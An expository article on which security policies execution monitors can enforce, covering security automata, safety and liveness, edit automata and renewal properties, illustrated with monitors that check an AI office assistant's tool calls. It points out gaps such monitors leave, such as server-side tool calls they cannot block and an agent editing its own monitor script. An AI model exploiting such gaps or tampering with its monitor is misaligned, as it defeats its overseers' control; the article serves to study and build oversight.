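# Which security policies execution monitors can enforce, and why information flow is not among them

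## What does it mean for a monitor to enforce a policy?

An execution monitor watches a program as it runs and intervenes before a forbidden action takes effect. Firewalls, operating systems and virtual machines act as monitors, and developers now also put monitors around language-model assistants that read files, send email and move money for their users. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider gave the first formal account of which security policies a mechanism can enforce by observing only the steps a program takes. His answer and its later refinements depend on how one defines a policy and its enforcement.

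### An assistant, a salary file and an email

Suppose an office assistant can read a file of salaries and send email to anyone. Its owner imposes one rule, "no send after read", which means that once the assistant has read the salary file, it may not send any more email. Schneider used the same rule as his first worked example, though he had downloaded programs in mind rather than language models.

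The owner wants the rule to keep salaries from leaking. Policies with that aim concern information flow, which means what an observer can infer about secret data from watching a program behave. Recipients of the assistant's emails should learn nothing from them about anyone's salary, whether an email quotes a figure or its wording merely depends on one. However, the rule itself constrains only the order of two actions, not what recipients can infer about salaries.

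A run is one execution of the assistant from start to finish. An action is a step that matters to the rule, here *read* or *send*, and the trace of a run is the sequence of its actions. If the assistant emails two people, opens the salary file and finishes, the trace is *send, send, read*, which obeys the rule. The trace *read, send* breaks it. A run with no actions has the empty trace, which also obeys the rule. A prefix of a trace is any initial part of it, so *read* is a prefix of *read, send*. The theory also allows infinite runs for programs that have no planned end, such as web servers.

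### Where the monitor sits

A language model cannot open a file by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes the usual arrangement. The developer gives the model a list of tools, specifying each tool's name and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The developer's application carries out the operation and returns the output to the model. The model then continues, and the loop repeats until it makes no more tool calls. The office assistant needs two tools, one that takes a file path and one that takes an address and a message.

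The monitor operates between a request and its effect. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes an example in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user can register a script that runs before each tool call, receives the tool's name and arguments, and can deny the call. When the sample script denies a shell command that would delete a whole directory, Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

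The sample script needs no memory of earlier calls, whereas "no send after read" needs a little. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, set out the general cycle. The monitor keeps a state *s*, a summary of everything relevant so far. When the agent issues a tool call *t*, the monitor suspends it and computes the state Δ(*s*, *t*) that would follow. If the policy rules that state out, the monitor discards it, blocks the call and returns an explanation to the agent. Otherwise the tool runs and the computed state becomes the current one. For the office assistant the state only has to record whether a read has happened. A *send* is harmless before that point, and after it a *send* would lead to a forbidden state. (A state machine that stops the program at such a point is called a security automaton.)

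*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a monitor called FORGE as a descendant of tools that rewrote a program's binary code to run security checks alongside its instructions. FORGE instead puts the checks where the agent invokes its tools, and its policies refer to model calls, messages between agents and tool calls rather than machine instructions.

A monitor can check only the actions that reach it. Schneider warned that his rule captures the informal requirement only if the definition of *send* includes every way of sending a message, and that some of these may lie deep inside the system. For the office assistant, a shell command that uploads a file is a *send*, and so is a request for a web page whose address contains a salary. Where a tool runs also matters. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers, and a developer's application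 normally learns of such a call only after it has finished, too late for a monitor inside the application to block it. The developer would have to leave the tool switched off or accept that the monitor cannot block its calls. The theory mostly sets these problems aside by assuming that every relevant action reaches the monitor and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor's code or memory.

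### Policies and properties

Schneider defined a security policy as a predicate on sets of runs. A policy *P* is either true or false of the set *R* of all runs that a program could produce. The definition uses the whole set, even though a monitor watches only one run, because some ordinary requirements make no sense for a single run.

Compare two policies. The first is that no run touches file F. To check it, one looks at each possible run in isolation, and the program satisfies the policy if every run passes. A policy of this sort is called a property. In symbols, *P* is a property if there is a test *p* on single runs such that, for every set *R*,

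P(R) ⇔ ∀r ∈ R: p(r)

The second policy, from Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009), requires the average response time over all runs to be under one second. Suppose a program has ten possible runs, each answering one request. Nine take half a second and one takes three seconds, so the average is 0.75 seconds and the program satisfies the policy. A second program whose only possible run is that same three-second run violates it. A test that examines runs one at a time would have to accept the three-second run for the first program and reject it for the second, so the policy is not a property. If the policy instead required the average *within* each run to be under one second, it would be a property, and the first program would violate it on its slow run.

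Ligatti, Bauer and Walker give another policy that is not a property in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). It requires the cryptographic keys a program uses across all its runs to be uniformly distributed, and the idea of uniform distribution doesn't apply to a single key.

The distinction matters for monitors in a second way. If a property holds for a set of runs, it holds for every subset, because each remaining run still passes the test on its own. This is not true of the average-time policy, since removing the nine fast runs from the first program leaves a set that violates it. A monitor that stops programs removes runs and replaces them with shorter ones, so under a policy of this kind, stopping one run can turn a compliant program into a violating one.

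### Safety and liveness

A further distinction among properties is between safety and liveness. Lamport (1977) introduced it in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, where he found that he needed two kinds of proof for programs with several processes running at once. A safety proof establishes that something will not happen. His example was partial correctness, which means that a program started on correct input never stops with an incorrect output. A liveness proof establishes that something must happen, such as the program terminating.

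Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the informal descriptions into a pair of exact definitions. A property is a safety property if every violation shows up at some identifiable, finite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Write s ≼ r for "*s* is a prefix of *r*", and let *s* stand for a finite sequence of actions. Then *p* is a safety property when

∀r: ¬p(r) ⇒ ∃s ≼ r: (∀t: s ≼ t ⇒ ¬p(t))

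If a run breaks the property, then so does every continuation of some finite prefix of that run. "No send after read" meets this condition because once the trace has reached *read, send*, no later action can unsend the email. Alpern and Schneider's examples include mutual exclusion, where two processes must never be in a critical section of code at the same time, and first-come-first-served, which a system irreparably breaks by serving a request ahead of an older one.

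A liveness property is one that any unfinished run can still come to satisfy:

∀s: ∃t: s ≼ t ∧ p(t)

Termination is a liveness property, and so is guaranteed service, the requirement that every request eventually receive a response. If a user has asked the office assistant a question and waited an hour, the requirement is not yet broken, since the answer may still come. No finite trace ever amounts to a violation. (Alpern and Schneider attached a line of Cicero's to this definition: while there's life there's hope.)

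Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "No user is denied the printer forever" is a liveness property, but it becomes a safety property if we change it to "No user is denied the printer for more than a minute", as Schneider observed of a similar case. The violation then occurs at an identifiable point, the end of the minute, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

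Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties, such as theequirement that the assistant never sends after reading and eventually answers its user. But Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property *P*, let *S* be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let *L* be the set of all runs except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. The runs in both *S* and *L* are then exactly those in *P*. If *L* were not a liveness property, some finite prefix would have no continuation in *L*, so all its continuations would lie in *S* but outside *P*. Removing them from *S* would leave a smaller safety property that still contained *P*, contradicting the choice of *S*.

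### Soundness and transparency

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) treat a monitor as a device that turns one sequence of actions into another. The input is what the program attempts, which nobody outside can observe, and the output is what takes effect. They require the monitor to be sound, meaning that every output obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of every attempted run that already obeys the policy.

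Four simple monitors for "no send after read" show that a monitor can meet one demand and fail another. Each row lists what takes effect when the assistant attempts a compliant run and when it attempts a violating one.

| Monitor | Attempt: *send, read* | Attempt: *read, send* | Sound | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets everything through | *send, read* | *read, send* | no | yes |
| Lets nothing through | nothing | nothing | yes | no |
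| Drops every email | *read* | *read* | yes | no |
| Stops the assistant at a *send* that follows a *read* | *send, read* | *read* | yes | yes |

How much a transparent monitor may change a run depends on what "preserves the meaning" covers. On the strictest reading, the output must match the input action for action. Ligatti and colleagues also allow a looser reading, in which the output need only be equivalent to the input by some standard that suits the system. For example, closing a file twice may count as the same as closing it once, and the order in which two files are opened may not matter. The system's designer chooses the standard, but the policy must never accept one run and reject an equivalent one.

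Timing can matter too. A monitor could hold back a compliant run's actions and release them all later without changing the finished output. But this delay would block a program that needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. A language-model agent is usually in that position, since it continues from the results its tools return. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a study of monitors for tool-using agents, therefore requires transparency at every step, meaning that as long as the proposed actions comply, the actions that have taken effect must match those proposed so far.

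Soundness is much easier to achieve than transparency. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement "conservative" if it is sound but not necessarily transparent, and they point out that a conservative enforcer may output nothing, whatever the program attempts. This works for any property that the empty run satisfies. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), had assumed that the empty run is always acceptable, because for the properties that interested them it would always be all right not to run the program at all.

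A silent monitor would break some policies, such as the requirement that every run contain an audit record. Among safety properties, it would break only the one that no run satisfies. Every run is a continuation of the empty run, so if the empty run breaks a safety property, every other run does too. Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2005 that no other sound monitor can enforce the property that no run satisfies either.

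For this reason, a claim that a monitor "enforces" a policy means little unless we know what happens to compliant runs. Ray defines a monitor's utility loss as the probability that it alters an action that was in fact compliant. This measure is needed because some rules for agents depend on a fallible judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. For these rules, Ray derives a statistical bound on the rate of missed violations, and acknowledges that sometimes the only way to meet the bound is to block everything.

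## Which policies can a monitor enforce if it can only stop the program?

Schneider studied monitors that can only stop the program and that use no information beyond the steps they observe. This excludes compilers and theorem provers, which examine a program's code to learn about all its possible runs, and tools that modify a program before it starts. From this description he derived three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it, and together they define a safety property. But a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce every safety property. Later authors worked out which ones it cannot enforce, and why.

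### Three conditions

The first condition holds because a monitor watches a single run and applies its test *p* to that run alone. The program therefore satisfies the policy exactly when each of its possible runs passes *p*, which makes the policy a property. A limit on the average response time over all runs fails this condition because it can't be checked one run at a time.

The second condition holds because a monitor has no information about the future. Suppose the owner of the office assistant requires a log entry after every read of the salary file. The trace *read* violates this rule and *read, log* satisfies it. If the monitor lets the read go ahead, the assistant may crash before it writes the entry, and the violation stands. If the monitor stops the assistant at the read, it blocks runs that were going to comply. So in an enforceable policy a bad prefix has to stay bad. For every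 finite trace *s*,

¬p(s) ⇒ (∀t: s ≼ t ⇒ ¬p(t))

Thirdly, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, since a rejection that never comes prevents nothing. For every run *r*, with *s* again finite,

¬p(r) ⇒ (∃s ≼ r: ¬p(s))

The requirement that a program terminate meets the first two conditions and fails this one. Every finite run satisfies it, so no finite prefix is bad. A run that goes on forever violates it, but a monitor has no step at which it could have intervened.

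Together, the last two conditions imply that if *r* violates the policy, then some finite prefix *s* of *r* already violates it, and so does every continuation of *s*. This is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

Access control passes the test, because a forbidden operation remains a violation whatever follows it. Schneider gives an example from electronic commerce that a monitor can only partly enforce. Once a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than delivering it, but it cannot guarantee delivery. The seller may stop, and as long as the service could still arrive, no finite trace counts as a violation.

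### The security automaton

Schneider specified enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has four parts:

- a set *Q* of states, which may be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning that one could number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- a set *Q₀* of initial states, taken from *Q*;
- a countable set *I* of input symbols, which here are the program's actions;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and an action and returns the set of states that may come next. This set can be empty.

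While reading a trace, the automaton keeps a set *Q′* of current states, which starts as *Q₀*. On each action *a*, it replaces *Q′* with the union of the sets δ(*q*, *a*) for all *q* in *Q′*. If *Q′* becomes empty, the automaton rejects the trace. A monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and feeds it each action before the action takes effect. If the automaton can make a transition, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor stops the program.

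The automaton for "no send after read" needs two states, *closed* (the assistant has not read the salary file) and *opened* (it has). It starts in *closed*, where a read moves it to *opened* and every other action leaves it in *closed*. In *opened*, a send has no transition, and every other action leaves the automaton in *opened*. The table shows the automaton's steps on the compliant trace *send, read, read* and the violating trace *read, send*.

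| Trace | Attempted action | Current states before | Current states after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *send, read, read* | *send* | {closed} | {closed} | goes ahead |
| | *read* | {closed} | {opened} | goes ahead |
| | *read* | {opened} | {opened} | goes ahead |
| *read, send* | *read* | {closed} | {opened} | goes ahead |
| | *send* | {opened} | none | monitor ends the run |

Suppose the owner adds a second rule, that the assistant may send at most three emails per run. The automaton for this rule counts emails with the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has no transition for a send from state 3. Both rules can be enforced at once by a combined automaton whose states pair a state of the first automaton with a state of the second. It has eight states and starts in (closed, 0). It has a transition for an action only if both original automata allow the action, so it rejects a trace exactly when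 at least one of them does. For example, the second rule forbids a send in (closed, 3), and the first rule forbids one in (opened, 1).

Two separate monitors running together would have the same effect, so developers can write a long policy as a collection of short rules. Schneider added that different parts of a system can then enforce different rules, and that if all the actions relevant to a rule occur at one component, only that component needs to be trustworthy.

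### Safety properties that stopping cannot enforce

"No user is denied the printer for more than a minute" is a safety property, yet a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the program. An automaton for this rule has to treat the passage of time as one of its inputs. As the minute runs out, the monitor can halt the print server, but the clock keeps going and the user's wait exceeds the limit anyway. Schneider observed that the difficulty disappears if the limit is a number of execution steps instead of seconds, because a halted program takes no more steps. (The user still has no printer, of course. The monitor has enforced the letter of the rule.)

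The example assumes that the monitor has enough control over the program to stop it from producing further input to the automaton, which is one of three assumptions behind Schneider's construction. Some systems don't allow this. In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) consider programs that continually read inputs from their surroundings and must respond at every step. Halting such a program or delaying its response isn't feasible, so their monitor corrects faulty inputs and outputs instead.

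A security automaton may have infinitely many states, so the model also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack. For example, to enforce the safety property that a variable always equals the sum of its previous values, a monitor has to store a running total, which may grow without bound. Schneider did not regard this as a practical limitation, because the mechanisms that enforce real security policies need only modest storage.

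The remaining assumption is that every relevant action reaches the monitor and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. An AI office assistant allowed to edit the script that checks its tool calls would violate this assumption.

Schneider also considered monitors that notify the program of a violation instead of ending the run. A hook in Claude Code does this when it denies a tool call, since the model learns the reason and can try something else. Being able to choose between notifying and stopping doesn't change which policies a monitor can enforce, but a monitor that *must* notify can enforce fewer, because under some safety properties a program can reach a point at which no further step is acceptable. If the printer rule limits the wait to a number of steps, this happens when a user has waited for the maximum number and the printer is still unavailable.

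### The exact theorem

Schneider's conditions are necessary for enforcement. In 2005 Ligatti and colleagues found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, provided that the monitor can prevent any action by stopping the program. They used a deterministic form of the security automaton, the truncation automaton, whose transition function returns a single next state or the instruction to halt:

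δ: Q × A → Q ∪ {halt}

Here *A* is the set of actions, and δ must be computable. Ligatti and colleagues required soundness together with the strictest form of transparency, an exact match for compliant runs. A truncation automaton can enforce a property in this sense if and only if

1. it is a safety property,
2. the empty run satisfies it, and
3. an algorithm can decide, for every finite run, whether that run satisfies it.

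These conditions suffice because the automaton can use the whole trace so far as its state. When the program attempts an action *a* after a trace *s*, the automaton uses the algorithm to test whether *s* followed by *a* satisfies the property. If it does, the automaton allows the action. If not, it halts the program, leaving the trace *s*, which either passed the test one step earlier or is empty. The automaton never halts a compliant run, because every prefix of a run that satisfies a safety property also satisfies it. It halts any run that violates the property, because some finite prefix of that run fails the test.

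The conditions are also necessary. A truncation automaton has to stop every violating run at some finite point. If the run could still become compliant after that point, the automaton would also stop a compliant run. The empty run must be acceptable because a program that attempts no actions produces the empty run, and the automaton cannot add actions to it.

The second condition excludes just one computable safety property, the one that no run satisfies and no sound monitor can enforce.

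The looser standard of transparency, which accepts equivalent runs, adds little to what such a monitor can enforce. For example, suppose a program can only open and close a single file, on a system where opening and then closing the file counts as doing nothing. The policy requires the file to end up closed. This is not a safety property, because closing the file repairs the violation created by opening it. But a monitor can enforce the policy by halting the program when it first tries to open the file, since every compliant run is equivalent to the empty one. Ligatti and colleagues thought such cases were probably uncommon in practice.

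### Computability

Viswanathan's *Foundations for the run-time analysis of software systems* (2000) made explicit the condition that an algorithm can test finite runs, which Schneider had left implicit. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) illustrates why the condition is needed, using a model in which the monitor can also inspect the program's code. In the example, the policy is that a program must eventually halt, and *p* rejects every run, however short, of any program that might not halt. A bad run is therefore rejected from its first step onward, so *p* meets all three of Schneider's conditions. But computing *p* would mean solving the halting problem, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

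Viswanathan showed that the remaining policies are exactly the co-recursively enumerable ones. Each has a procedure that takes a program as input, eventually reports a violation if the program violates the policy, and otherwise runs forever. Hamlen and colleagues proved the equivalence again for their own model. To build the procedure from a monitor, one lists the finite prefixes of the program's possible runs and applies the monitor's test to each. In the other direction, the monitor runs the procedure on the program's code for as many steps as the current run has events, and rejects the run if the procedure reports a violation.

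This class is larger than the class of policies enforceable by analysing a program before it starts. Such an analysis must produce an answer in finite time, so it works only for decidable policies. "Never write to the disk's boot sector" is not decidable, because predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever write there is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor can still enforce this policy by stopping the program when it attempts the write.

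However, Hamlen and colleagues found that Viswanathan's class is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce. One reason is that the monitor's intervention may break the policy. In their model the end of a run is an event in the trace, so "no program may end" is a safety property with an easily computed test. A monitor that responds to violations by ending the program can enforce neither this policy nor the requirement that a program write an audit record before ending. The theorem about truncation automata avoids this problem because stopping adds no action to the trace. In that setting the audit requirement isn't a safety property, since a run without a record becomes compliant as soon as the program writes one.

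The second reason is timing. Suppose a service lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back or interrupt them. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. The policy is that no program uses the resource after its announcement. A monitor can easily detect such a use, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. To prevent this, the monitor would need to determine, when a program makes its announcement, whether that program could ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. Detecting a later use and predicting one are tests that approve exactly the same programs, so a policy defined by the programs it approves does not distinguish between them, although only the undecidable test would prevent simultaneous use.

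Hamlen and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower class, the policies in Viswanathan's class that program rewriting can also enforce. A rewriter takes a program and produces, in finite time, a new one that must satisfy the policy. If the original already satisfied the policy, the new program must be equivalent to it. A rewriter can insert a monitor's checks into a program's code, as Schneider and Erlingsson's prototypes did for Intel machine code and Java.

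Rewriters can also enforce some policies that monitors cannot. For example, an administrator may want to hide the existence of a secret file from programs that can list its directory. A program satisfies this policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. The policy lies outside Viswanathan's class, so no monitor can enforce it. A rewriter can enforce it by altering the program so that every listing omits the file. This preserves the behavior of programs that would have ignored the file and prevents other programs from reacting to it, so the rewriter does not need to determine which kind it was given. There are also policies that rewriters cannot enforce. If two programs count as equivalent when they halt on the same inputs, no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program halts on at least one input.

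### Actions a monitor can see but not prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for the clock in the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and those it can only observe. A clock tick is only observable. For most parts of a computer system, an administrator's decision to change a user's permissions is also only observable.

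Two policies with time limits are both safety properties by the usual definition, but a monitor can enforce only one of them. The enforceable policy forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks that follow, but it can block logins until enough ticks have passed. The other policy requires a delivery within three time units after every request, unless the system stops in the meantime. After *request, tick, tick, tick* the policy still holds, but one more tick violates it, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick.

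Basin and colleagues therefore strengthened the definition. Let *O* be the set of actions that the monitor can observe but not prevent, and let *U* be the set of possible runs, which might exclude runs in which time stands still. Every violating run in *U* must now have a finite prefix that does not end with an action in *O* and cannot be extended to a compliant run in *U*. Assuming that an algorithm can recognise the finite runs in *U*, a policy is enforceable if and only if it meets this stronger condition, the empty run complies with the policy, and an algorithm can decide which finite traces are prefixes of compliant runs in *U*. If every action is controllable and every run is possible, these conditions reduce to the three for truncation automata.

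If the office assistant fetches web pages with a tool that runs on the model provider's servers, the owner's application is notified of each fetch only afterwards, so a fetch is only observable. The monitor then cannot enforce the rule "no fetch after read". In the violating trace *read, fetch*, it could last have intervened at the read, when the run might still have complied. Refusing every read would prevent the violation but also block compliant runs. The monitor can enforce "no send after fetch", because the violation occurs at the send, which it can block.

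Basin and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can decide whether a policy is enforceable if the policy is written as a finite-state automaton or in linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about the order of events. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means that they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Adding explicit time limits to the logic raises the memory requirement to exponential. No algorithm can decide enforceability for every policy written as a pushdown automaton, which has an unlimited stack for storage. For enforceable policies in the finite-state and temporal-logic cases, Basin and colleagues showed how to construct the monitor automatically.

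### How much a monitor has to remember

The all-purpose truncation automaton stores the entire trace, which is far more than most rules need. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that remember only which actions have occurred, without their order or number. After allowing an action *a*, such a monitor adds *a* to a set, and it bases every decision on the current set and the action the program is attempting. (Fong considered only finite runs and placed no limits on computing power.)

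These monitors are strictly weaker than security automata. For example, a policy might allow only the traces *a, b, c, d* and *b, a, d, c* and their prefixes. The monitor's set is {*a*, *b*} after either *a, b* or *b, a*. It must allow *c* next to permit the first trace and *d* to permit the second, so it also allows *a, b, d, c*, which the policy forbids.

These monitors can easily enforce "no send after read", since they only have to check whether the set contains a read. They can also enforce several established security policies. Under the Chinese Wall policy, a consultant who has seen one company's data may not look at a competitor's. Another policy classifies programs by what they do, for example as browsers or editors. A program that has opened a network connection counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

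A monitor that records only the set of past actions cannot enforce a rule that every email needs a fresh approval. It should refuse another send after *approve, send* and allow one after *approve, send, approve*, but the set is the same in both cases. Fong lets the monitor delete items from its set. If each send deletes the approval, the monitor can enforce the rule. He proved that such monitors still cannot enforce some policies, whichever deletions are chosen.

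Fong arranged monitors in a lattice according to which past traces they can distinguish. Monitors that record the full trace are at the top, and monitors with no memory, which can only ban certain actions outright, are at the bottom. Monitors that record only the set of past actions lie in between, as does stack inspection, a Java mechanism that bases decisions on which functions are currently running. Each of these two can enforce a policy that the other cannot. Stack inspection keeps no record of a function once it has finished, so it cannot enforce "no *b* once *a* has run". The set of past actions shows that *a* has started and finished before, but not whether *a* is running again now, so a monitor that records only this set cannot enforce "no *b* while *a* is running".

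These comparisons depend on what counts as an action. If the system labels every action with its position in the run, the set of past actions also records their order, so a monitor that stores only this set can enforce every policy that a security automaton could enforce without the labels.

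## What more can a monitor enforce if it can hold back, drop or insert actions?

Many monitors can do more than stop a program. For example, a hook in Claude Code can deny a single tool call and let the agent carry on, which a truncation automaton cannot do. In 2003, Ligatti and colleagues modelled monitors that edit a program's actions and worked out what each editing power adds. The extra powers add a great deal if the monitor can hold actions back while it considers later ones, but they usually add nothing if it must release every action of a compliant run before considering the next. A monitor often can't wait in this way with a language-model agent, because the agent needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

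### Four kinds of monitor

A truncation automaton lets each attempted action through or stops the program. A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions that the program never attempted, but it can't drop single actions. An edit automaton can do all of this.

Suppose the office assistant attempts *read, send, read* under the rule "no send after read". A truncation automaton stops the assistant at *send*, so only the first *read* takes effect. A suppression automaton can drop *send* and let the assistant continue, which leaves *read, read*.

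In 2005 Ligatti and colleagues reduced the edit automaton to two moves. Its transition function is

δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·})

where *Q* is the set of states, *A* is the set of actions and the dot stands for no action. Write (*q*, *a*; σ) for an automaton in state *q* when the program's next attempted action is *a* and the rest of its attempted run is σ. The label on each arrow shows what takes effect.

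- Insert: (q, a; σ) —a′→ (q′, a; σ), if δ(q, a) = (q′, a′)
- Suppress: (q, a; σ) —·→ (q′, σ), if δ(q, a) = (q′, ·)

After the automaton inserts an action, the program's own action *a* remains pending, and the automaton processes it again from the new state. Suppressing *a* discards it. To let an action through, the automaton inserts a copy of it and then suppresses the original. To stop the program, it suppresses every action from that point on.

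### When every action must go ahead at once

Ligatti and colleagues define two standards stricter than conservative enforcement, which requires only soundness. Precise enforcement also requires that, during a compliant run, exactly the actions attempted so far have taken effect before the monitor processes the next one. Ray's transparency at every step is a similar requirement. Effective enforcement also requires soundness, but the finished output only has to be equivalent to the compliant run, so the monitor can delay actions and release them later.

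Under precise enforcement, all four kinds of automaton enforce exactly the safety properties if the program can attempt any sequence of actions. This theorem applies to finite runs and to computable properties that the empty run satisfies.

The rule that a log entry must follow every read of the salary file shows why. A monitor that can only stop the assistant can't enforce this rule, because it can't determine at the time of the read whether an entry will follow. Holding the read back, dropping it or adding a log entry doesn't help, because the assistant may go on to write the entry itself. The monitor's output would then not match a compliant run step by step.

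The argument applies to any property under which a bad run can still become good. The only properties it doesn't apply to are the safety properties, which a truncation automaton can already enforce.

The proviso about the program matters, though, because sometimes a developer has checked or modified the code beforehand so that only certain runs are possible. Suppose every run acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and then releases it, and the owner decides to allow only one use. A truncation automaton would have to stop the program at the second use, leaving the resource unreleased. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and let the release through. An insertion automaton can add the release and then stop the program.

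Now suppose the owner instead requires at least one use. An insertion automaton can add the missing use just before the release, but a suppression automaton has nothing useful to drop. Ligatti and colleagues proved that in restricted systems like this one, insertion automata can precisely enforce every policy that suppression automata can, and some that they cannot.

### When the monitor can wait

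Effective enforcement lets a monitor enforce more policies, even when the program may attempt any sequence of actions. One example from 2003 is a policy that requires users to log in with authentication. The system offers an unauthenticated login, *ulogin*, and an authenticated one, *alogin*. The run *ulogin, alogin* is equivalent to *alogin* alone, but two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one.

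A truncation automaton has no good response to *ulogin*. If it allows the action, the user may do nothing more, and the output would then break the policy. If it stops the program, the next action might have been *alogin*, in which case the attempted run would have complied with the policy, and the empty output is not equivalent to that run.

A suppression automaton drops *ulogin* and waits. If *alogin* follows, the automaton lets it through, and the output is equivalent to what the user attempted. If nothing follows, the output is empty, which also complies. This works because the dropped action was unnecessary in every compliant run. An insertion automaton could not enforce this policy, because if it added an *alogin* and the user then logged in properly, the output would contain two *alogin* actions.

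In the next example, by contrast, an insertion automaton can enforce the policy and a suppression automaton cannot. Passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket, before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, an insertion automaton can add the missing action. A suppression automaton cannot let the boarding through, because the passenger may never show a ticket. It cannot drop the boarding either, because the passenger may show a ticket later, and boarding and then showing a ticket is not equivalent to only showing a ticket.

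Some policies require a monitor that can both suppress and insert actions. In a small market, a customer who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples, in either order. An edit automaton can hold back the first half of a purchase until the customer attempts the other half, then release both together. Databases handle transactions similarly, recording a series of changes and applying either all of them or none.

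If every run is finite, an edit automaton can effectively enforce any computable property that the empty run satisfies. It holds back actions until the run so far complies, then releases them. If the run never complies again, the actions still held back never take effect.

### Renewal properties

Infinite runs require more care, because an action the monitor holds back might wait forever. In 2005 Ligatti and colleagues identified a class of properties for which this does not happen to compliant runs. They call *p* an infinite renewal property if, for every infinite run *r*,

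p(r) ⇔ the set {s ≼ r : p(s)} is infinite

where *s* ranges over finite prefixes. In words, a compliant infinite run keeps returning to a point at which everything so far complies, and a violating one eventually stops doing so. The definition places no restriction on finite runs.

One renewal property is the policy "eventually audits", which requires every run with at least one action to include an audit. The table shows what the construction does when the assistant attempts *read, send, audit, send*.

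| Attempted action | Does the attempted run so far comply? | What takes effect | What the monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *read* | no | nothing | *read* |
| *send* | no | nothing | *read, send* |
| *audit* | yes | *read, send, audit* | nothing |
| *send* | yes | *send* | nothing |

If the assistant never attempts an audit, nothing takes effect, and the empty run complies. A truncation automaton could not enforce this policy while leaving compliant runs unchanged, because "eventually audits" is a liveness property, not a safety property.

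The construction works for every computable renewal property that the empty run satisfies. A compliant infinite run has infinitely many compliant prefixes, so every action eventually takes effect. A violating infinite run has only finitely many, and the monitor releases no actions beyond the last one. Every safety property is a renewal property, because all prefixes of a compliant run comply and only finitely many prefixes of a violating infinite run do.

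Some ordinary requirements fall outside the class. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. With a single file, an endless compliant run keeps returning to a moment when the file is closed, and the monitor can release what it has held. With two files, the program can overlap its use of them:

*open 1, open 2, close 1, open 1, close 2, open 2, close 1, open 1, …*

The program eventually closes every file it opens, so the infinite run complies. But at least one file is always open after the first action, so the only compliant prefix is the empty one. The monitor cannot release part of the run early, because the program might stop at that point and leave a file open in the output, so it would hold back the whole run forever.

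Termination isn't a renewal property, because an endless run violates it even though every finite prefix complies. The one exception to the renewal boundary is when only one compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute it. The monitor can then ignore the program and carry out that continuation itself. Ligatti and colleagues thought this added relatively little.

### What happens to a run that breaks the rule

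Soundness and transparency barely constrain the output for a violating run, which only has to comply with the policy. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found how much freedom this allows when they tried and failed to derive the market automaton from the theorem published with it. The automaton that Ligatti and colleagues had drawn by hand gave different outputs from the one constructed by following their proof.

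| Attempted run | Output of the hand-drawn automaton | Output of the constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|
| *pay 1, take 1* | *take 1, pay 1* | *pay 1, take 1* |
| *take 1, pay 2, take 2* | *warn* | nothing |
| *take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2* | *warn, take 2, pay 2* | nothing |

The two outputs are equivalent on the compliant run in the first row. In the last row, a customer takes one apple without paying and then buys two apples. The hand-drawn automaton issues a warning and lets the later purchase go ahead. The constructed automaton outputs only the longest compliant prefix of the customer's attempted actions, so it releases nothing more after the unpaid apple.

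Bielova and Massacci concluded that both automata effectively enforce the policy. The original example described the policy only in English, so they had to supply the exact test themselves, including for several cases that the text left unclear. They also gave a procedure for turning a policy written as a finite-state automaton into a monitor that queues the actions it holds. This makes the construction practical for such policies, but the resulting monitor still cuts off bad runs instead of repairing them. They left open how to establish that a monitor someone has written enforces the intended policy, and how to specify the way it should correct violations.

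Under "no send after read", a monitor can likewise end the run at the forbidden email or drop only the email. Both approaches are sound and transparent, but they are not equally useful to the owner.

### When the program needs a result

In the audit example, the assistant attempted an email while the monitor was still holding back the read. A real assistant would usually wait for the file's contents first. If it cannot continue without them, it will never reach the audit, and the monitor will never release the read.

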